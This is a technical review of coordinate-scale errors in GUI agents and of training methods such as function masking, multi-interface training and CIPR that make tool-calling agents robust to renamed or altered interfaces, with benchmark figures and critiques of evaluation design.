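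The single-dot test by Shi and colleagues is better evidence, because they knew where the dot was. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered as if the 1600 by 1000 image were 1389 by 868, and its rescaled answers were within 0.3 to 2.3 pixels of the dot. When an image is over its size limit, its successor, Claude Sonnet 5.5, sometimes gives coordinates in the original frame and sometimes in the resized one. The researchers chose between the frames by checking which one put more of the points on dark lines in the drawing. That works on a mostly white sheet with many symbols, but it would help little with a single click on a crowded screen.

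Hidden resizing is a fault of the harness and not a habit of the model. The model answered correctly for the image it received, and further training on GUI tasks wouldn't tell it the size of an image it never saw. Gemini 4's grid answers were different, since the prompt had asked for another scale. Sending a screenshot small enough to escape resizing separates the two cases. The fault disappears, while a model with a grid habit still writes grid positions. (The screenshot shouldn't be close to 1000 pixels in either direction, or the two scales will nearly coincide.)

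The fault can also look like a reasoning failure. Jahin and Parvez paired their instructions so that "left of" and "right of" the same icon have different targets. If a model clicked in nearly the same place for both, they took this as a sign that it had ignored the relation. This happened in 41% of GPT-5's failed pairs before they corrected the coordinates and 24% afterward. A shrunken frame puts separate clicks closer together, so some pairs of answers had only seemed identical.

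Some published results may still contain scale errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 hit none of the targets on real desktop screenshots, compared with 36.3% on artificial ones. The real targets are much smaller (a median of 0.05% of the image, compared with 1.3%), and the paper attributes most failures there to models not finding the right region. That may well be correct, but a wrong scale would also produce clicks outside every candidate region. Plotting the misses, as described above, would show whether the scale was wrong.

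### What conversion hides

Many evaluations avoid these problems by converting each model's answers before they carry out a click. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, tested five models on tasks in ten mock phone apps, and every model wrote positions in its own way. For a button at (540, 1800) on a phone screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels, the answers would look roughly like this:

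| Model | Convention | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Expressions with the screen's width and height | (540/1080, 1800/2400) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Decimals from 0 to 1 | (0.5, 0.75) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0 to 1000 grid | (500, 750) |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 0 to 1000 grid | (500, 750) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 to 999 grid | (500, 749) |

Mixing up the last two grids would hardly matter, because clicks would be off by at most 2 or 3 pixels on this screen. But reading Kimi's decimals as pixels would send every click to the top left corner.

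Tang and colleagues were right to convert coordinates, because they wanted to know whether agents give away personal data unnecessarily, and an agent that can't press a button never reaches the form where it might do so. Conversion also suits ComponentBench's comparison of modes. But a good score after conversion doesn't show that the model can use any other scale, and the difference can be large. In the first and last rows of the Gemini 4 table, the same model found 85% of the symbols on the drawings when the request and the reading of its answers suited it, and 27% when the researchers asked for pixels and read its answers as pixels. A benchmark could report both kinds of score with little extra work.

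Target coordinates may also need converting. *MedSPOT* (Shakeel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find the right control in medical imaging software, in tasks with two or three steps. It stores each target's box as percentages of the image, from 0 to 100, and converts them to pixels for scoring. The model's click must also be in pixels for the comparison to be meaningful.

The six failure types include "edge bias", "far miss" and "toolbar confusion", but none covers a wrong scale, so an undetected scale error would be counted under another type. If the harness read decimal coordinates as pixels, for example, every click would land in the corner and could be counted as edge bias. Edge bias accounts for 129 of Qwen2-VL-7B's 210 failures, but the count alone can't show whether the model favors edges or its coordinates were on the wrong scale.

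*MedSPOT* also scores models that choose an image patch more leniently than models that write coordinates. A written point must fall inside the target's box, while a patch-based model scores a hit if a small region around its predicted point overlaps the target. GUI-Actor, which chooses patches, completed the most tasks, 43.5%, ahead of Qwen3-VL with 35.0%. The lenient rule may account for some of that lead, and scoring GUI-Actor's points under the stricter rule would show how much.

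### Crops, rotations and stale coordinates

An agent that zooms in has to work with two coordinate frames, one for the crop and one for the full screenshot. Suppose it takes a crop whose top-left corner is at (800, 300) on the screenshot, doubles the crop's width and height, and sees an icon at (200, 100) in the enlarged image. To find the icon on the full screenshot, the agent has to halve the icon's coordinates and add those of the corner, which gives (900, 350).

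Shi and colleagues found that two of the four zooming agents they tested couldn't reliably convert positions in a crop to positions in the full drawing. These two, built on Gemini 3.8 and Qwen3-VL, counted the symbols as accurately as when the researchers cropped the drawing for them, but placed only 64% and 21% of their points correctly. When the researchers did the cropping and converted the positions, 95% and 70% of the points were correct. Both models had already found the symbols in the crops, so a harness that converts crop positions automatically would avoid most of these errors.

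Coordinates can also go out of date. Suppose a button is at (540, 2200), near the bottom of the same phone screen, and the user turns the phone on its side. The screen is now 2400 pixels wide and 1080 high, so the old position is off the screen. On the 0 to 1000 grid, the old position was (500, 917), which now corresponds to pixel (1200, 990) and may still work if the button is near the bottom centre. An agent that writes grid positions could therefore reuse old coordinates for some time before anyone noticed.

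Changing the display density, the setting that makes everything on the screen larger or smaller, moves the controls without changing the number of pixels. An old position can therefore miss its target on any coordinate scale.

It's tempting to treat every such failure as a habit of copying earlier coordinates, but there are several other possible causes:

- The harness took the screenshot before the screen had finished rotating.
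- The harness had the new screenshot but converted the answer with the old width and height.
- The agent looked at the new screen and couldn't find the button in its new place.
- The layout moved again between the screenshot and the click.

A log of the screenshot's size, the model's raw answer and the final click position would rule out some of these explanations. If the raw answer is identical to one from before the rotation, copying is likely, although on a grid a button can have the same position in both layouts. If the raw answer is right for the new screenshot but the click is wrong, the conversion is at fault. To check for copying more directly, a researcher could give the model the new screenshot in a fresh conversation, with no earlier coordinates to copy. If it then clicks in the right place, it can handle the new layout, and something in the earlier conversation caused the error.

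## Training agents on more than one action interface

Several training methods are meant to keep an agent from relying on fixed interface details learned in training. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from agents that call tools through text, so applying it to GUI agents is again an inference.

### What reward on one interface leaves open

Suppose an agent's prompt lists two actions with descriptions, `click` ("press the element with this identifier") and `type` ("enter text into the element"). One policy uses the descriptions to choose an action. Another has only learned to output the word `click` for buttons. Both output `click("e12")` to submit an expense form, and both earn the full reward.

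Reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward over the training inputs $D$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x, a)]$$

If the two policies act identically on every input in $D$, they have the same $J$, so training on the reward can't favor either. Imitation has the same problem, because both policies give the recorded action the same probability. Adding tasks doesn't help if the action names stay the same. The policies differ only when `click` is renamed `press`, which happens after training. *One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) starts from this argument and proposes a training method, which I describe after two older remedies.

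### Hiding the names

The oldest of these remedies is function masking, which *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) used to train small models to call functions. It replaces the names of functions and parameters with random strings, moves default values into the descriptions, and rewrites the reference answer to match. The names change from one example to the next, so memorizing them is useless and the model has to use the descriptions.

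One of their examples resembles the problem with coordinate scales. A model learns that a parameter called `timeout` takes a whole number of seconds, and it keeps writing whole numbers even when another function requires the format "10s".

When Lin and colleagues masked the names in a test set, the accuracy of an existing model, xLAM-1B, dropped sharply, while their own model lost much less. Their model had trained with masking, but also on 7,500 extra examples in which no function fits the request, so masking may not explain the whole difference. Another experiment varied only the share of masked training examples. With more masking, the model learned more slowly on the benchmark it trained on but did better on a different one.

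Masking doesn't have to lower accuracy with ordinary names. In *ToolPRM* (2025), which trains a model to guide another model's function calls, masking some of the examples raised the average score from 84.90% to 85.61%. But masking removes only one cue, so an agent can still learn that the right tool tends to come first in the list. A GUI agent with a masked tool name could also keep writing every position on a 0 to 1000 grid, unless the training varied the scale.

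### Varying the interface

Multi-interface training, also called domain randomization, changes more than the names. The term comes from robotics, where developers vary conditions such as friction and lighting in a simulator to prepare robots for real conditions. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, by replacing about 4,000 ordinary training examples with altered ones that had typos, reworded descriptions, duplicate tools or misleading names.

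The table shows accuracy on their benchmark, calculated from the clean scores and the drops they report. "Misleading information" covers cases such as a tool whose name suggests a low price but whose description gives a higher one. The last column counts only the agent's next attempt after its first call returns an error.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Unchanged | Misleading information | Tool errors |
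|---|---|---|---|
| No tool training | 60.8% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| Imitation, ordinary examples | 59.8% | 15.5% | 2.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary examples | 63.8% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, altered examples | 64.3% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

Training on the altered examples raised accuracy after a tool error by 8.9 points over training on ordinary examples, even though the altered examples contained no tool errors. More than half of that gain recovered accuracy that ordinary reinforcement learning had lost compared with the untrained model. The imitation agent almost never recovered from an error, much like the agent that kept calling an unavailable tool in the experiments by Lv and colleagues.

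Zhou and colleagues left all misleading information out of one training run to test how much variety helps with changes that training didn't include. Accuracy on cases with misleading information rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. It reached 30.3% when a training set of the same size included misleading information. Training on other changes therefore gave a little over a third of the benefit of training on the relevant one, which is a problem for developers who can't predict how an interface will change.

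### Comparing the agent's choices

Multi-interface training scores each version of an interface separately, without checking whether the agent makes the same choice in two versions of the same task. Tajdini and colleagues propose Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), which adds this check.

CIPR first gives every tool and argument a neutral name, so `forecast(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`, but keeps the descriptions the same. Unlike function masking, CIPR also does this after training, with an adapter that renames the incoming tools and translates the agent's calls back.

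For each training example, a program then builds an altered copy of the interface. It adds a degraded version of every tool, such as one marked as deprecated or missing an argument the task needs. It gives all the tools new neutral names and shuffles their order. Because the program made the copy, it can match each tool in it to the original.

During training, CIPR compares the agent's probabilities for matching tools. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the neutral names and $p'(a)$ its probability in the altered version. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

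$$D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_a p'(a) \ln \frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Answering without a tool counts as an action too. The training treats $p$ as fixed, so only $p'$ moves toward the other.

Here is an invented example with two tools, one that submits the expense form and one that discards it. The user wants to submit. Under the first set of names the agent chooses "submit" with probability 0.9 and "discard" with 0.1. In a copy with new names and the reverse order, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The penalty is

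$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31$$

If training moves the second pair to 0.85 and 0.15, the penalty falls to about 0.01. The matching is essential because, if the program compared tools by position in the list, an agent that chose "submit" with probability 0.9 both times would get a penalty of 1.76 even though its choices were consistent.

An agent that prefers "discard" equally strongly in both versions gets no penalty at all, so CIPR keeps the ordinary task loss to teach the right choice:

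$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}_{\text{rescore}}] + \lambda_2\, \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}_{\text{rollout}}]$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control how much consistency counts. For the rescoring term, the program takes one response, changes only the tool names, and compares the probabilities at each decision. For the rollout term, the agent writes separate responses under the two interfaces, and the program compares the averages. The responses are separate because the agent's reasoning may need to change when twins are present.

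A twin doesn't exist in the first interface, so its probability there is zero, which would make the penalty infinite. The method therefore replaces the zero with a tiny constant. With a constant of $10^{-12}$, a 10% chance of calling the twin adds about 2.5 to the penalty, eight times the 0.31 above. The rollout term therefore also discourages the agent from calling twins. But when ordinary multi-interface training discouraged these calls with a lower reward instead, accuracy on one group of tests was 51.4%, compared with 51.7% without the change.

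### Function calling

Tajdini and colleagues trained two small models by reinforcement learning on 3,920 examples. They then tested the models on 2,501 items from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, with 13 kinds of change that they say they excluded from training.

In the hardest tests, the list contains two tools that do the same thing, and the one with the familiar name is slower or more expensive. For instance, `religion.get_origin` costs $0.210 per call and `religion.get_origin_1` costs $0.010, so choosing the first counts as an error. In one version the user asks for a cheap or fast option, and in the other the user only asks the agent to describe the tools before it decides.

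| Model and training | Names in the test | Unchanged | Typos and distractors | Cost and speed, preference stated | Cost and speed, not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, standard | Original | 73.3% | 71.6% | 29.3% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, standard | Neutral | 70.7% | 68.9% | 46.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, multi-interface | Neutral | 74.0% | 71.5% | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, CIPR | Neutral | 74.9% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 42.3% |
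| Qwen3.5-4B, standard | Original | 84.8% | 84.2% | 84.8% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, standard | Neutral | 84.6% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, multi-interface | Neutral | 84.8% | 84.1% | 84.2% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, CIPR | Neutral | 85.0% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 73.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the loss from changed interfaces as "nearly 25%" and the part that CIPR recovers as "10.5%". The first figure fits the larger model's fall from 84.8% to 60.2%, which is 24.6 percentage points, or 29% of its original accuracy. It is the worst of the three groups of tests for this model, and the average loss over the three is 8.4 points. The second figure is also in points, but it matches the multi-interface row, 70.7 minus 60.2. CIPR itself gains 12.8 points on this model, about half of what was lost. (A 9-billion-parameter CIPR model also scored 70.7%, which may be where the number comes from.)

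Many of these errors are mild. An agent that calls the more expensive tool has still done the task if the user stated no preference.

The consistency penalty accounts for only a small part of the improvement. On the smaller model, with the preference stated, accuracy rose by 24.3 points. Neutral names alone gave 16.7 points, training on varied interfaces added 5.5, and the penalty added 2.1. Each version was trained only once, so a different random seed might change a lead of 2 points. The tests of speed are also not entirely new to the agent, since some twins in training were described as slower. With no preference stated, the smaller model's lead over multi-interface training averaged 4.7 points on speed and 0.7 on cost. The larger model doesn't show this pattern, as its leads were 1.8 points on speed and 2.7 on cost.

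Another benchmark, RoTBench, corrupts the names of tools and parameters. On its corrupted lists, the larger model's accuracy was 39.7% with CIPR and 49.0% with multi-interface training, both with neutral names. CIPR therefore isn't a reliable improvement over varying the interface.

When the smaller model was trained with a single extra tool instead of the twins and shuffling, it chose correctly 70.8% of the time if the right tool came before its less efficient equivalent, but only 16.5% if it came after. Neutral names had removed one bias, but the agent had picked up another based on position. With twins and shuffling, the figures were 60.5% and 46.9%, so order still had some effect.

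### WebShop again

Tajdini and colleagues also retrained AgentLM-7B, one of the models whose WebShop score fell sharply in PIPE. They used the released model as a teacher and trained a copy to make the same choices under neutral names, adding only the rescoring term.

Renaming `search` and `click` to `find` and `press` lowered the released model's score from 78.9 to 5.5. With the new training and the adapter, the agent scored 81.0. The released model scored 75.7 with the adapter alone, so most of the recovery came from the adapter. The 75.7 is surprising because meaningless symbols had reduced the same model to 2.4 in PIPE. A log of the action names the released model wrote would show whether it used the neutral ones or the adapter let `click` through.

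The result without the adapter is better evidence that training changed the model. The retrained agent scored 76.0 when it saw `find` and `press` directly. When the researchers swapped the names, so that each suggested the other action, both models scored zero. The retrained agent could use an unfamiliar name but still followed a familiar name when the description contradicted it.

### Matching a click to an element

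CIPR would work in much the same way for a GUI agent if the harness only renamed `click` or renumbered the elements. Mark numbers are also easy to match with identifiers, since the harness records that box 7 and e12 are the same button.

Coordinates are harder because many points stand for one element. The probability that an agent clicks "Submit" is the sum over every point in the button's box $B$:

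$$P(\text{Submit}) = \sum_{(x,y) \in B} \pi(x, y)$$

A model that writes digits doesn't provide this sum directly, but a harness could estimate it by sampling. If 15 of 20 sampled clicks land on "Submit", 3 on "Cancel" and 2 on empty space, the estimates are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. If the model chooses a patch instead, the harness can add up the weights of the patches on the button. Where boxes overlap, as with a "like" button on a product card, the harness must also work out which element would receive the click.

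Clicks on empty space have no matching identifier, so CIPR would treat them like calls to a degraded twin and penalize them heavily. That is right when the agent misses a button, but not when it drops a Scratch block, which often has to land just outside another block. Penalizing every unmatched point would train the agent to avoid the actions that need coordinates. Leaving steps with unmatched points out of the comparison would be safer.

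Some actions also don't match one to one. Filling in a text field, for example, takes two actions with coordinates. The rescoring term assumes that the same reasoning fits both interfaces, but the two agents may see different things. It would therefore suit a new set of mark numbers better than a switch from page text to a screenshot.

### Demonstrations converted to coordinates

Developers already convert training data between interfaces by matching elements. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues trained web agents that see only screenshots. Most of the demonstrations came from a Gemini agent that read the accessibility tree and named its targets by identifier. The harness saved a screenshot at every step and converted each identifier into a position on it, so the new agents trained only on coordinates.

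For a separate set of more than 7 million grounding examples, the harness picked a random point inside the element's box, usually near the middle, so that the exact centre wasn't the only correct answer.

In one comparison using the same 2,700 task instructions, an agent trained on converted demonstrations completed 53.0% of tasks on the WebVoyager benchmark, and one trained on human demonstrations completed 35.4%. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because people explore more and take detours, while an agent that reads the tree goes more directly to its target.

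But converted data can contain only the actions that the teacher used. Only the human demonstrations included scrolling within a particular element and dragging, and the final agent struggled with both. When trained on human data alone, the agent sometimes scrolled a single element, but after training on the mixture it almost always tried to scroll the whole page.

With a limit of 100 steps, the larger MolmoWeb agent completed 78.2% of WebVoyager tasks, and its teacher, Gemini, completed 85.6%. MolmoWeb's use of coordinates is only one possible reason for the gap. Gemini is also probably a much larger model, and it didn't have to read text from a picture.

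### Clicks mixed with tools

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCUA*, trained an agent to combine coordinate clicks with tools that do several steps at once, such as creating a pivot table. They started from recordings of ordinary GUI work and used a language model to invent tools that could replace parts of each recording. They linked each tool call to the real screenshot that followed the steps it replaced. They then changed some of the calls back into clicks and removed those tools from the list of available tools, so the agent also practised without them.

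After this and a further stage of reinforcement learning, the agent completed 46.85% of 333 desktop tasks, while a version trained only on GUI actions completed 42.05%. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that mixed training is more effective, but the two agents also had different actions available in the test. When limited to GUI actions, the mixed agent completed 42.9%, or about three more tasks than the GUI-only agent. Nearly all of its advantage therefore came from having the tools during the test, and there is little sign that training with them made it better at using the screen.

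Practice with tools may still have helped ToolCUA use them well. It was the only model in the study that completed more tasks when it had tools as well as GUI actions. Five other models completed fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, fell from 61.9% to 48.4%.

Its clicks were always coordinates, though, and so were MolmoWeb's. Neither study trained a model on several ways of naming the same button and then tested it on another. A study could do this by training one model on both coordinates and identifiers, training a second on coordinates only for the same number of steps, and testing both with mark numbers.
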